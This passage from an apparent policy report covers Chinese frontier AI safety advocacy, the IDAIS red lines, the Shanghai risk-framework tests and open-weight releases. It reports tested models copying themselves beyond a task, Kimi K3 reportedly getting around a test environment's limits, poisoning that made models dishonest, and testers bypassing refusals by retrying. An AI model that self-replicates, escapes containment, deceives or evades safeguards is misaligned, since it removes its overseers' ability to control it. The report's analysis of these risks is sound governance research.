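So far the evidence favours Lee's account of the binding rules, while the frameworks show growing concern about frontier risk within the same bureaucracy. TC260's grading standard could show whether that concern will constrain developers. If a model that resists shutdown receives the highest risk grade and its developer is barred from releasing it, however acceptable its political answers are, China will have a real limit on frontier AI. If the developer can offset the failure with good scores for content and privacy, the state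 will still control the model's political answers but will not have secured control over its behaviour.

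## Chinese scientists as advocates of frontier safety

A few Chinese scientists warned about loss of control years before Xi mentioned it in July 2026. In Acharya's account, localization depends on credible local advocates like them.

### A small circle with good access

Andrew Yao, a dean at Tsinghua University, is the most prominent Chinese scientist advocating frontier safety. MIRI quotes his June 2025 warning that "once large models become sufficiently intelligent, they will deceive people." Yi Zeng has gone further, telling the UN Security Council in 2023 that AI might cause human extinction. That year he also signed an open letter calling for a pause in giant AI experiments. In April 2026 he said that nobody has a practical way to keep superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) safe enough.

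Xue Lan, a policy scholar, mainly criticizes institutions. He called existing agreements on AI fragmented at the same event as Zeng. In 2023, Ya-Qin Zhang asked governments and companies to invest heavily in frontier safety research, according to CHAI's *Prominent AI Scientists from China and the West Propose Joint Strategy*.

These positions lead to different policies. If Zeng is right, more research money may remain insufficient for a long time, and a pause makes sense. Yao sounded more hopeful in July 2025. Yicai Global's *AI’s Rapid Rise Demands Urgent Global Control, Chinese Turing Laureate Says* reports his view that people everywhere can have better lives if safety governance works, and that Shanghai could become a centre for such governance.

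Chinese scientists can reach officials whom foreign campaigners rarely meet. In April 2025 the computer scientist Zheng Nanning briefed the Politburo, the Party's 24 top officials, on AI. Three months later he told the World AI Conference that an AI directing its own training might develop in ways humans cannot predict or control. Concordia AI, a Chinese social enterprise that works on AI safety, considers this warning notable because of the earlier briefing, according to its newsletter *Special Edition* (2025). The public warning is only weak evidence of what Zheng told the Politburo in private.

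The group of advocates is small, though. *Singapore Consensus 2026*, an international report on safety research priorities, lists Yao, Xue, Zhang, Zhou Bowen of Shanghai AI Laboratory and Brian Tse of Concordia AI on its steering committee (Casper and Mindermann, 2026). All five also took part in a scientists' meeting in Shanghai a year earlier. An increase in statements is therefore weak evidence that more people support frontier safety.

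### Five meetings and their red lines

That Shanghai meeting was part of the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), which Yao and Zhang founded in 2023 with Yoshua Bengio of Canada and Stuart Russell of the United States. A Western non-profit, the Safe AI Forum, organises the series, but Chinese institutions have co-hosted it, so the results are harder to dismiss as foreign.

The second meeting, in Beijing in March 2024, produced the red lines that later campaigns cite. IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024) lists five:

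- No AI system should be able to copy or improve itself unless humans expressly approve and assist.
- None should act to increase its power and influence "unduly".
- None should substantially increase anyone's ability to design weapons of mass destruction, or violate the biological or chemical weapons conventions.
- None should be able to carry out, on its own, cyberattacks that cause serious financial losses or equivalent harm.
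- None should be able to consistently mislead its designers or regulators about whether it is likely or able to cross the other lines.

Three of these lines, on copying, cyberattacks and deception, concern what a system is able to do, so a developer could cross them inside a laboratory without harming anyone. This standard is much stricter than anything in China's diplomatic proposals. The signatories included Zhang Peng, the head of Z.ai, and Li Hang, the head of research at ByteDance.

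The signatories also wanted governments to register large models and training runs, and wanted developers to prove that they would not cross the lines. Countries would get access to global markets only if an international audit found that their rules met a common standard. Beijing would find this measure hard to accept because it would let other countries restrict trade in the name of safety, which Xi calls "overstretching" national security.

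The scientists presented the red lines to senior Chinese officials at a private meeting the next day. The officials "expressed enthusiasm", according to *Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines*, an article by FAR.AI, the American group behind the Safe AI Forum, but this did not commit them to anything.

The red lines changed at each later meeting:

| Meeting | Main concern | What happened to the red lines |
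|---|---|---|
| Beijing, March 2024 | AI that copies itself, seeks power, deceives or helps attackers | Five lines, three of them on ability |
| Venice, September 2024 | A world unprepared for an AI catastrophe | Proposals for enforcing the Beijing lines |
| Shanghai, July 2025 | Models that already undermine their makers' control | Lines on behaviour, which outsiders can verify |
| London, April 2026 | Criminals and terrorists who use AI for cyber and biological attacks | Thresholds that trigger testing and delay |

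At Venice the scientists turned to enforcement. *Scientists Call for Global AI Safety Preparedness to Avert Catastrophic Risks*, also from FAR.AI, reports that they called AI safety a "global public good" and proposed emergency agreements between countries, safety guarantees from developers and research on verification. In Shanghai they asked for an international body to coordinate standards for actions that AI must never take. IDAIS's *Bringing together senior scientists from around the world to mitigate extreme risks* reports that they also wanted "safe-by-design" systems, built to be safe from the start. Limits on what an AI does are easier to define than limits on what it is able to do, but a regulator may notice a violation only after the model has acted.

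The signatories of the London statement, which Tsinghua AIR's *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤:防范人工智能驱动的攻击行为对社会造成大范围危害* (2026) prints in full, expected people with minimal resources to gain some state-level cyberattack capabilities within a year. They asked governments and developers to agree on thresholds for dangerous cyber capabilities, though the statement does not use the words "red line". A model that reached a threshold would have to be tested before release and might have to be withheld, though not necessarily permanently. The statement mentions loss of control only near the end, as a later danger.

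The scientists had softened "never" to "not yet" before any government negotiated with them. In return, they also asked for a "legal compact" instead of purely voluntary promises. Such a compact should be easier for Washington and Beijing to accept than the Beijing list, because both fear terrorists with powerful AI and neither would have to give up its own use of such systems. But if no criminal was involved, it would do little about a model that its own developer could not control.

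### Red and yellow lines in a laboratory

Concordia AI and Shanghai AI Laboratory, a non-profit research institute, have tried to make red lines specific enough to test. They published their Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in July 2025 as voluntary guidance for developers.

In the framework, a red line is an outcome that nobody should tolerate, and a yellow line is an early warning that a model could contribute to one. The drafters set these lines by analysing where people will deploy a model, who or what might cause harm, and which of its capabilities would make the harm possible. One red line for biology is "lowering barriers to acquiring and proliferating harmful biological agents". *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026) notes that the framework pairs this line with standard tests of hazardous knowledge and laboratory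 skills.

The results place each model in a green, yellow or red zone. Developers can release a green model with routine monitoring, while a yellow one needs stronger safeguards and controlled deployment. Developers must suspend development, deployment or both of a red model until they have reduced the risk. This requirement is close to what companies promised at Seoul.

The drafters also follow the "AI-45° Law", which Zhou Bowen presented in 2024. Zhou argued that safety should improve in proportion to capability, so that a graph of one against the other would rise at 45 degrees. Despite its name, the law is a recommendation. Safety and capability have no common unit, so nobody knows how much safety equals a given gain in coding ability. Proportional progress also never requires a developer to stop, so Zhou needed warning lines and red lines as well.

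The slogan has political appeal because Chinese officials habitually pair development with security. Zhou's law plots the two on a graph, which puts a foreign concern into terms officials already used. In July 2025, Huo Fupeng, an official from the economic planning agency, praised the law as a leading Chinese example of thinking about frontier safety.

### What the tests found

Shanghai AI Lab's *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) applied the framework to eighteen models, including DeepSeek's V3 and R1, several of Alibaba's Qwen models, Meta's Llama, GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4. No model crossed a red line, and none crossed a yellow line for cyberattacks or uncontrolled AI research. Most were in the yellow zone for persuasion and manipulation, and the researchers could not rule out the yellow zone for most models on biological and chemical risks. They rated most models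 green for deception and self-replication, and did not assign a zone for collusion between AI agents.

The self-replication test addressed the first of the Beijing red lines. The researchers had each model manage an overloaded service on a small computer cluster and recorded whether it made copies of itself. Larger models did so far more often. The smallest Qwen 2.5 model never succeeded in copying itself, the middle one succeeded 40% of the time, and the largest succeeded every time and always made more copies than the task required. Claude Sonnet 4, which was at least as capable, completed the task without ever making too many copies, so the researchers concluded that good safety training can keep a capable model from behaving recklessly.

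Under the Beijing wording, the largest Qwen model had arguably crossed a red line, although its defenders could say that the test supplied the tools and so counted as human assistance. The Shanghai researchers put it in the yellow zone. They reserve red for unauthorised copying that causes widespread and critical disruption to digital infrastructure, and they acknowledge that a small test environment cannot measure this. No model could therefore have crossed that red line in their test. Because the red line is crossed only after the disruption has happened, any prevention has to happen at the yellow line, where release is still allowed.

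The yellow line for self-replication is also provisional. The researchers proposed it, a safety score of 0.4, from the same results they then judged by it. In their summary, they place most models in the green zone and certain reasoning models in the yellow. But in the detailed chapter, they conclude that AI agents are in the yellow zone and find that models that reason step by step copied themselves less recklessly.

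In version 1.5 of *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested thirteen newer models, including GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Moonshot's Kimi K2, but none from DeepSeek. They found that training data with only 1–5% bad examples could make a model dishonest in unrelated areas, and that telling agents to be careful gave only superficial protection. Their overview of the tests no longer assigns risk zones, so it is hard to tell whether models have moved closer to the red lines.

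Such ratings go out of date quickly. Nine months after the laboratory rated every model green for cyberattacks, the London signatories wrote that frontier systems could find and exploit flaws in every major operating system and browser.

A Chinese developer has since helped to write guidance that contains red lines. In November 2026, staff of Z.ai and Concordia AI published the *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), a companion framework for models that anyone can download. It adopts the red and yellow lines from version 2.0 of the Shanghai framework. Its own list of risks omits loss of control because Tse, Galeev and colleagues see no substantial evidence that open release makes that risk worse.

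### CnAISDA and the company promises

CnAISDA gives several of these scientists an organisation that foreign governments can talk to. Its members introduced it at the Paris AI summit in February 2025. According to Concordia AI, Huo became the first official to confirm publicly that its founders had government support that July. But CnAISDA has no known power to make a company submit a model for testing or delay a release.

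Its first major public activity was a safety session at the World AI Conference in July 2025, where it presented a new version of the promises seventeen companies had made the previous December. The AI Industry Alliance runs this scheme with the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a think tank under the industry ministry. The first five promises stayed the same. The drafters expanded the sixth to include preventing risks "in frontier fields" and assessing possible abuse more thoroughly, but they did not specify the risks, and they removed the references to agents and robots. A seventh promise commits companies to international discussions on safety.

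Five more companies signed: Honor, Vivo, ZTE, Sangfor and Qi An Xin. They mostly make phones, network equipment or security products, so their signatures add little to the control of frontier models. CAICT has also collected 43 examples of how signatories carry out their promises, but Concordia AI found them too generic to show much about what any one company does. Without that detail, outsiders cannot hold a company to its promises, and so far the scheme looks more like rhetorical adoption than localization.

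DeepSeek, one of the original signatories, has reportedly tested its models for self-replication and cyberattack capabilities, according to Zhang and colleagues, but it has not published the results. Outsiders therefore cannot tell which models it tested, how hard it tried to bring out dangerous behaviour, or whether any result would have stopped a release. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) gave failing grades to DeepSeek, the American company xAI and the French company Mistral, so poor safety practice is not limited to Chinese companies.

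In November 2025, CAICT published its own tests of fifteen open coding models from DeepSeek, Alibaba and Z.ai. It rated nine as medium risk and two as high risk. Non-experts obtained working attack code in about a third of attempts.

### What the ministries' experts put first

In the same month, CAICT ranked AI risks by severity, likelihood and the maturity of the technology. According to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #24*, CAICT gave loss of control a "medium-low" priority because the harm would be very severe but seemed unlikely in the near term. It still recommended long-term monitoring. It also observed that foreign tests emphasise frontier risks, while Chinese tests focus on whether models comply with domestic laws, policies and values.

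This ranking matters more than another statement from scientists would, because CAICT helps to set standards, tests models and manages the companies' promises. Wei Kai and Hu Naying of CAICT both signed the Shanghai statement, which warned that some models already undermine their makers' control. Only four months later, CAICT published its ranking, which put this danger well down the list, so the two had evidently signed as individuals.

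The ranking is a year old, and TC260 has since treated early signs of loss of control as reported fact. But the World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026), which Zeng co-led and to which Wei and Hu contributed, ranks risks in a similar order. It names crime, false information and failures of critical systems as the most pressing concerns, and calls for "forward-looking assessment" of catastrophic risks. It also recommends testing for dangerous capabilities before deployment, with thresholds set in advance. A group that Zeng also co-led went further in 2025, proposing international protocols to halt risky experiments and deployments.

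The internet regulator organises the World Internet Conference, so Zeng has an influential audience there, though it is less clear that the audience is listening. Concordia AI noted that official accounts of the main sessions in 2025 barely mentioned AI and did not address its safety. The minister of state security likewise left loss of control off his list of AI risks in September 2026. Security and industry officials control the rules that companies must follow, while the scientists can mostly only advise.

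### From Venice to the emergency plan

Emergency preparedness is the idea most likely to have passed from the scientists to the state. In Venice in September 2024, Yao, Xue and others called for international agreements and institutions to prepare for AI emergencies. That December, TC260 released a draft guide to emergency response for generative AI. In February 2025 the government listed AI security alongside earthquakes and infectious diseases in its national emergency plan, and at a Politburo study session in April, Xi called for early warning and emergency response. Zhang and colleagues present most of this sequence as a sign of growing consensus, but they do not show that one step caused the next.

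The timing and the scientists' access make some influence plausible, but China's ambassador had already asked the Security Council for "effective risk warning and response mechanisms" in July 2023, fourteen months before Venice. The scientists may have chosen a phrase that officials already liked. TC260 also had a domestic model in Chinese emergency law, and used the same four phases of prevention, monitoring, response and recovery. Its guide deals with incidents at AI services inside China, whereas the scientists wanted agreements between countries.

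The influence of a proposal by Zhang and colleagues, most of whom work at Chinese universities, would be easier to trace. They want regulators to require frontier safety policies, in which a developer states in advance which dangerous capabilities it will test for and what it will do if a model has them. They place these policies in the first two phases of the emergency system, "prevention" and "monitoring", so that officials could adopt a foreign practice as part of an existing duty. If TC260 later requires capability thresholds under those phases, and its drafters cite the proposal or consult Zhang and colleagues, the link will be documented.

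## Comparing the wording of Chinese and Western statements

Chinese and Western documents on AI increasingly use the same words, which may reflect a shared policy or only a shared vocabulary. Shared wording between Chinese scientists and officials is equally hard to interpret.

### How to measure it

A good comparison uses documents with a similar date, legal force and audience. Singer does this by comparing the promises that Chinese companies made in December 2024 with the Seoul commitments, since both are voluntary lists that companies signed within seven months of each other. If someone compares a Chinese regulation with an American politician's speech, most of the differences they find would exist between any regulation and any speech.

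A researcher can compare two short texts by aligning them clause by clause. This reveals clauses that one text lacks, which are easy to overlook when reading one document after the other. But the researcher has to judge which clauses correspond, and matching clauses may still differ in who can enforce them.

For dozens of documents, researchers usually code by hand. They label each relevant passage with the risk it describes or the remedy it proposes, then compare the labels, which work across languages. Because people label things differently, a careful team has two coders work on the same passages and calculates how far they agree beyond chance. A common measure is Cohen's kappa:

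κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the share of passages on which the coders agree, and p_e is the share on which they would agree by chance. If they agree on 80% of passages and chance alone would give 50%, kappa is 0.6. A high kappa shows that the coders apply the labels consistently, but the labels may still be too broad. For example, a single label for "loss of control" could cover anything from a minor malfunction to a model that escapes its developers.

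Computers can compare far more text than human readers can. The simplest measure, Jaccard similarity, divides the number of distinct words two texts share by the number of distinct words in both texts combined. Newer software converts each text into a list of numbers that represents its meaning and compares the lists, which works even when the texts are in different languages. With either method, a small change in wording usually changes the score only slightly. Replacing "must" with "may" removes an obligation but hardly lowers the score.

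Translation can distort the results further, because official translators tend to choose established English phrases, which makes two texts look more alike than the originals. Governments also use many of the same diplomatic phrases. As Siddiqui, Ibrahim and colleagues note in *Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance* (2025), China co-sponsored an American-led UN resolution in 2024 on safe, secure and trustworthy AI. When officials from both countries later repeat the resolution's wording, the match mainly shows that both countries supported it.

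Software can partly correct for stock phrases by multiplying the count of each phrase by log(N/n), where N is the number of documents in the collection and n is the number that contain the phrase. A phrase found in every document then scores zero, because log 1 is zero. This works best if the collection includes documents from many countries. With only Chinese and American texts, the software can't distinguish agreement specific to those two countries from the language that all diplomats use.

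### What published comparisons found

Siddiqui and colleagues hand-coded 44 documents, 30 Chinese and 14 American, collected in April 2024. They read the documents in the original languages and extracted 430 passages. They rated an overlap strong if most or all of the material agreed, moderate if there were also key differences, and weak if most of it showed different understandings or emphases.

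| | Strong | Moderate | Weak |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risks | Lack of transparency to users, poor reliability | Lack of robustness, bias, lack of explainability, dangerous capabilities, weak cybersecurity | Privacy |
| Remedies | Using AI to improve safety, consulting stakeholders | Outside audits, licensing, watermarks, model evaluations, adversarial testing | Risk assessments, disclosure, controls on inputs, liability, pilot schemes |

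The two countries agreed more about the risks than about the remedies. They overlapped only weakly on some remedies, including risk assessments and disclosure, which any red line would depend on.

The moderate rating for dangerous capabilities also covers some large differences. In his 2023 executive order on AI, President Biden asked how much a model would add to a person's ability to make a chemical or biological weapon, compared with using the internet. CAICT, the Chinese industry ministry's think tank, classed hazardous chemicals with gambling and pornography as illegal content. A model could pass the Chinese test by refusing to discuss forbidden substances and still give substantial help with a harmless-looking step in making one. TC260 mentioned chemical and biological weapons in a 2024 draft standard but removed the reference from a later draft.

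The researchers found some concern in the Chinese documents about models that copy themselves or evade human control, but much more in the American ones. They also found that American rules on adversarial testing focused largely on powerful general-purpose models, while Chinese rules applied to all kinds of AI. Both governments wanted testing, but only the American one clearly treated the most capable models as a separate class, a distinction at the core of the frontier norm.

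The American and Chinese passages are poorly matched by source. American executive agencies and the White House supplied 161 of the 189 American passages, or 85%, while companies supplied 115 of the 241 Chinese passages, or 48%, so the study partly compares the American government with Chinese companies. Siddiqui and colleagues did not calculate a reliability score such as kappa, although two of them rated each overlap separately and settled disagreements by discussion. They left out international declarations because they wanted to know what each country tells its own people. This removes many stock phrases, but the study therefore cannot test whether governments mean the same thing when they sign a text like the Bletchley Declaration.

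The findings are also dated. Trump has rescinded Biden's order, which supplied much of the American material, and TC260 has since made loss of control a central theme of its frameworks. Repeating the study could show that the Chinese government now writes more about this danger than the American government does.

Other comparisons are narrower. Zhang and colleagues cite Wasil and Durgin, who collected leaders' statements and found concern about intelligence explosions and loss of control in both China and the United States. Zhang and colleagues also cite the AI Frontiers project, which observed that Shanghai AI Lab's risk tests had moved closer to American and British ones. Similar tests are better evidence than similar statements because a laboratory has to spend time and computing power to run tests.

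*Toward Responsible and Beneficial AI* relies partly on counting how often topics appear. In the risk-assessment requirements of Chinese documents, it counts 52 mentions of AI in social governance, which it rates as highly significant, and 36 of systems with an economic impact, which it rates as moderately significant. Counts like these show what officials write about often, but a single clause banning something can matter more than many mentions of it.

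### One agreement, two texts

The Chinese and American accounts of the agreement that Trump and Xi reached in Washington in September 2026 are unusually easy to compare, because each government published its own in English within about a day. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) gives the American account, and *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), a report on ChinaTechNews.com, quotes both.

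| | American text | Chinese text |
|---|---|---|
| Status of the dialogue | The countries "established" it | The sides agreed on its "establishment" |
| Name | "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" | "AI Dialogue" |
| Subject | "risks and benefits related to SI" | "risks and benefits related to AI" |
| Next exchange | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" |
| Communication channel | For "SI incidents" | For "AI incidents" |

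The two passages use 40 different words between them and share 27, which gives a Jaccard score of about 0.68. The tally splits "U.S.-China" into two words and counts "agree" and "agreed" as one. Treating SI and AI as the same term would raise the score to about 0.76.

"Super intelligence" in the American text and "AI" in the Chinese text probably mean the same thing. Trump introduced "super intelligence" because he dislikes the name "artificial intelligence", and his administration uses it for the technology in general. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the White House said both sides had agreed to use the new name, but the Chinese government kept "AI" throughout its own text. The American text could be misread as covering only machines that do not yet exist, because "superintelligence" normally means AI far beyond human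 ability. A translator could accidentally create a real difference in scope by rendering "SI" as *chaoji zhineng* (超级智能), the usual Chinese term for superintelligence.

The translation of "incident" may cause more trouble. The Chinese phrase *rengong zhineng shijian* (人工智能事件) can mean an AI "event" as well as an AI "incident". The official English text has "AI incidents", but Xinhua's *China, U.S. reach consensus on eight outcomes in Xi's visit* (2026) has "AI-related incidents", which more clearly includes mistakes by people who use AI.

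CNN reported in September that in spring 2026 an American military analyst had used a chatbot to assess a Chinese cargo ship in the Middle East, and had produced a report wrongly stating that the ship was carrying nuclear components to Iran. Aircraft were already in the air when a senior analyst stopped the operation. 虎嗅网's *中美建立AI对话机制背景* (2026), a commentary on a Chinese business site, suggests that the case prompted the channel, since the two governments held talks two days after CNN's story, but neither government has made that connection. A channel for AI-related incidents would cover the case, but one for runaway models would not, because the chatbot had not escaped anyone's control.

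Neither government said what counts as an incident, how serious one must be to be reported, who decides, or how soon to notify the other side. Berkowitz noted most of these gaps when the agreement came out. The Chinese commentary adds that Beijing does not want Washington alone to set the reporting threshold. State media have read the agreement broadly. China Economic Net's *共促全球人工智能健康有序发展* (2026) connects it with false information, privacy leaks, biased algorithms and malicious use, and with keeping AI under human control.

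### Whether the dialogue has met

The words "next exchange" imply an earlier one. According to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI, to maintain close communication* (2026), China's commerce ministry described an AI discussion during trade talks in New York, a few days before the September summit, as the first dialogue. It was the first within the trade talks, but American and Chinese officials had already discussed AI in Geneva while Biden was president.

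Before the summit, the American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, hoped the two sides would agree in November on the main AI risks, including agents that get out of control (星島日報, *中美將於深圳重啟AI安全對話 商討風險管控與應急機制*, 2026). Trump was less ambitious. On the day he met Xi in Washington, he said he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and that China took the same position (Political Wire, *Trump Says No Moves Toward U.S.-China AI Guardrails*, 2026).

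Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. In the official Chinese account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), Xi asks for closer coordination on AI's safety risks and for AI to remain under human control, but the account does not mention the dialogue or the channel. Trump told NBC that the two leaders favoured "at least minimum guardrails" but "didn't get into the definition", according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) reported that he also repeated his opposition to global rules that might constrain AI. The most specific result was an understanding on human involvement in military decisions, which Bessent announced the next day.

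The leaders discussed AI in November, so both governments can claim to have held the "next exchange" on time. But by early December there was no public sign of a separate dialogue session, an agreed definition of an incident or a working channel. Trump and Xi expect to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

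### Loss of control, item by item

Whether a safety statement obliges anyone to act usually depends on five things: what triggers it, how serious the danger must be, who is responsible, what they must do, and what happens if they fail. The table uses these to compare two passages about keeping AI under control. One is from Bessent's speech in New York on 10 November, which Reuters covered in The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). The other is from Xi's speech in Shanghai in July, as MIRI quotes it.

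| | Bessent | Xi |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | The coming release of an advanced model, or a serious incident | AI "advancing at a staggering speed" |
| Threshold | None | None |
| Responsible actor | The American and Chinese governments | "We", apparently all countries |
| Duty | Share methods for testing models, keep human judgement in command, alert the other side | Improve laws, monitoring, early warning and emergency response |
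| Consequence of failure | None | None |

Bessent wants human judgement "firmly in command" and Xi wants AI "always under human control", so their stated aims are almost the same. They differ over what prompts their concern, as Bessent singles out advanced models before their release, whereas Xi responds to the general pace of the technology.

Bessent and Xi describe compatible duties, but Bessent describes what the two governments would do for each other, while Xi mostly describes systems that a country could build at home. China could build excellent monitoring and emergency systems without telling Washington anything.

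The threshold and consequence rows match only because neither Bessent nor Xi mentioned a threshold or a consequence. Counting these rows as matches would overstate how much the two men agree.

If a Chinese laboratory found that an unreleased model could disable its own shutdown script, China should, on Xi's account, have a way to detect and respond to the problem, and Beijing should, on Bessent's, alert Washington if it is serious. But neither passage requires the laboratory to stop work, specifies which test result counts as serious or explains what happens if Beijing doesn't alert Washington. An American laboratory would face equally few demands. The Seoul commitments covered more of these points because they tied a duty to a threshold.

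### What shared words are worth

MIRI interprets the Chinese statements hopefully, arguing that China has consistently shown a willingness to engage on global AI governance since at least 2017. Besides Xi's warning, it quotes Vice Premier Ding Xuexiang, who told the World Economic Forum in January 2025 that reckless competition between countries would lead to a "gray rhino", meaning an obvious threat that people ignore. Six months later, Premier Li Qiang called for a global framework with broad consensus "as soon as possible". Senior officials have repeated the message over several years and in different places, so it is unlikely to be the rhetoric of a single speechwriter.

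MIRI's memo collects only encouraging statements, so it cannot show how typical they are. It includes Xi's call to prevent loss of control, for example, but not his complaint in the same speech about "overstretching" national security. It also mixes statements by officials with statements by scientists such as Yi Zeng, who do not speak for the government.

The sceptics in the DigiChina forum focus more on what the words mean. Rebecca Arcesati thinks Xi's "loss of control" probably refers to AI systems going wrong in a general sense, but she sees one hint of a deeper worry in his distinction between risks inherent in AI and risks from its use. She adds that Xi had already warned of losing control in January, at a Politburo study session on future technologies in general. Xiaomeng Lu leaves open whether the change in tone is opportunistic, but thinks AI safety may be one of the few areas where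 Chinese and American interests begin to overlap.

These readings conflict less than they seem to. MIRI has good evidence that China is willing to talk, and the September agreement adds to it. The sceptics are right that this willingness is not agreement on what to prohibit. Their doubts apply to Washington too, since Trump endorsed "minimum guardrails" without discussing what they were.

Vague promises can still matter, because others can hold a government to them. In 1975, the Soviet Union signed the Helsinki Final Act, mainly to gain recognition of Europe's post-war borders. The agreement also contained promises on human rights, and the following year Soviet dissidents set up a group in Moscow to record violations. The authorities jailed or exiled many of its members, but foreign governments kept citing the promises.

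Critics of AI laboratories could use Xi's words in a similar way. If a Chinese company released a model that resisted shutdown, other governments and Chinese scientists could point out that Xi had wanted AI "always" under human control. The company might reply that its engineers could still cut the power. It would be harder for the company to argue if Washington and Beijing had agreed to treat any model's escape from a test environment into outside systems as a reportable incident. A government that concealed such a case would be breaking a specific promise.

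## Open models against Western norms of release

Several of the best Chinese developers publish their models' weights, with their government's encouragement, while the leading American laboratories keep the weights of their strongest models private. Weights are the numbers that training produces, and anyone who has them and enough computing power can run a copy of the model. A company that publishes them cannot shut down copies that run on machines it doesn't control.

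### Why the leading laboratories keep weights private

In 2019 OpenAI released its language model GPT-2 in four steps over nine months, starting with the smallest version, because it feared that people would use the model to mass-produce misleading text. It published the full model that November, after finding no strong evidence of misuse. The leading Western laboratories now usually keep the weights of their strong models private. They test a model, offer it to selected users, and then widen access through an app or an API (a connection that lets other software use the model).

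No treaty requires companies to keep model weights private. At the Seoul summit, companies promised to protect unreleased weights from theft, but not to keep weights unreleased. The signatories included Meta and Mistral, two Western companies that had already published weights. Companies that charge for access to their models also have a commercial reason to keep weights private, so it is hard to tell how much of the practice is due to caution.

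The safety argument against open release is still strong. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, a comparison by the UK's AI Security Institute, lists what the developer of a closed model can do after release: watch for misuse, ban users, improve safeguards when someone finds a weakness, and withdraw the model. A developer that publishes the weights permanently loses these options, because people can copy the model to private machines that nobody monitors. The developer can still train the model to refuse harmful requests, but anyone with the weights can often reverse that training. DeepSeek's V4-Pro occasionally refused the institute's hacking tasks, but the testers got past the refusals by trying again a few times.

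Most proposed red lines depend on someone being able to act once a model turns out to be dangerous. At Seoul, companies promised not to deploy a model whose risks they could not contain, and the Shanghai framework calls for developers to suspend a model in the red zone. Neither measure works on a model that others have already downloaded. The Straits Times reported that in August 2026 Kimi K3 got around the limits of a British test environment. Moonshot had already published the weights, so it could warn users or release a better version but could not recall the downloaded copies.

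### From DeepSeek to Kimi K3

DeepSeek made open Chinese models famous in January 2025 with R1, which reasons step by step before answering. Chinese models have since gained users abroad through low prices and improving ability, according to the Reuters report *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (AsiaOne, 2026). Alibaba has published many Qwen models since 2023 but kept its largest model of 2025, Qwen3-Max, closed.

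Moonshot unveiled Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026, the day before Xi's speech in Shanghai, and published the weights on 27 July. The model has 2.8 trillion parameters (Lv, 2026, *Moonshot AI Says Kimi K3 Is World's First Open-Source 3T-Class Model*). Fortune (2026) called it the largest open-weight language model available and put DeepSeek's V4 at 1.6 trillion. Before the release, Moonshot advertised "the next generation of open frontier models" in a notice (Hugging Face, 2026, *Kimi-K3*). The download is 1.56 terabytes (Willison, 2026, *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*). Few individuals own machines that could run it, so most copies will probably run on company, university and government servers.

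Supporters of open release make three main arguments for it.

One argument for open models is that they spread the benefits of AI. UK AISI agrees that they have real advantages, since users can keep their data to themselves, adapt the model, and rely on a version that no provider can change or discontinue. Open models are also cheap. At list prices, a long simulated network attack cost about $85 with Anthropic's Opus 4.5, $46 with Z.ai's GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with V4-Pro, although V4-Pro did not get as far. A government that fears losing access to American models has good reason to want one that nobody can withdraw, though that same property worries the testers.

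Chinese developers also argue that security teams can inspect open models, modify them and use them for defence. Hugging Face is a good example. It used GLM-5.2 to analyse the July break-in by OpenAI's agents because more tightly restricted American models had proved less useful. But publishing weights does not make a model transparent in the way that publishing source code makes a program transparent. Outsiders can test and retrain the model, but they cannot tell how it will behave by reading its trillions of weights.

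The third argument is that openness breaks monopoly, because nobody can cut off a user who already has a copy. But users may still depend on China for the next version and for the tools and services built around the model. Kendra Schaefer of Trivium China writes in the DigiChina forum that the popularity of China's open models gives the country a "once-in-a-generation opportunity" to make other countries dependent on Chinese technology, especially while cheap, open American alternatives are lacking.

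Version 3.0 of TC260's safety framework is more balanced, listing the defects of both closed and open models. The makers of closed models design the safeguards alone, by rules that outsiders cannot easily see or audit. Users cannot adjust these safeguards, which also handle context poorly. With open models, people can remove, weaken or bypass the safeguards, and nobody can repair every copy. The framework does not rank the two sets of defects, but an important difference is that a company can remove much of the secrecy around a closed model at any time by admitting auditors, whereas nobody can regain control of published weights.

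### Principle and business

Chinese developers and officials mainly dispute whether limiting a dangerous model requires withholding its weights, which is a dispute over how the frontier norm applies ("applicatory contestation"). They rarely argue that such models should have no limits. Chinese companies promised in 2024 to red-team their models, and Z.ai staff helped write a framework for managing the risks of open ones. Chinese companies also challenge the validity of the narrower rule that the strongest weights should stay private, mostly by publishing their own. Zimmermann and colleagues found that norms survive disputes over application unless the disputes become permanent. The dispute over withholding weights could become permanent because each new release renews it.

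The companies' motives look largely commercial. Three days after unveiling K3, Moonshot stopped taking new subscribers because it had run out of computing capacity, according to Scientific American's *China’s open AI strategy is changing the race*. Publishing a model's weights lets other companies run it on their own computers, so it can spread even when its maker lacks the capacity to serve everyone. Moonshot also released K2, in July 2025, on the condition that any product with more than 100 million monthly users or $20 million in monthly revenue prominently display the name "Kimi K2". When Chinese officials considered export limits in 2026, industry participants reportedly objected on commercial grounds, warning that limits would slow innovation and make it harder to compete abroad, according to TechRepublic's *China Considers Export Controls on AI Models, Training Data and Chip Technology*.

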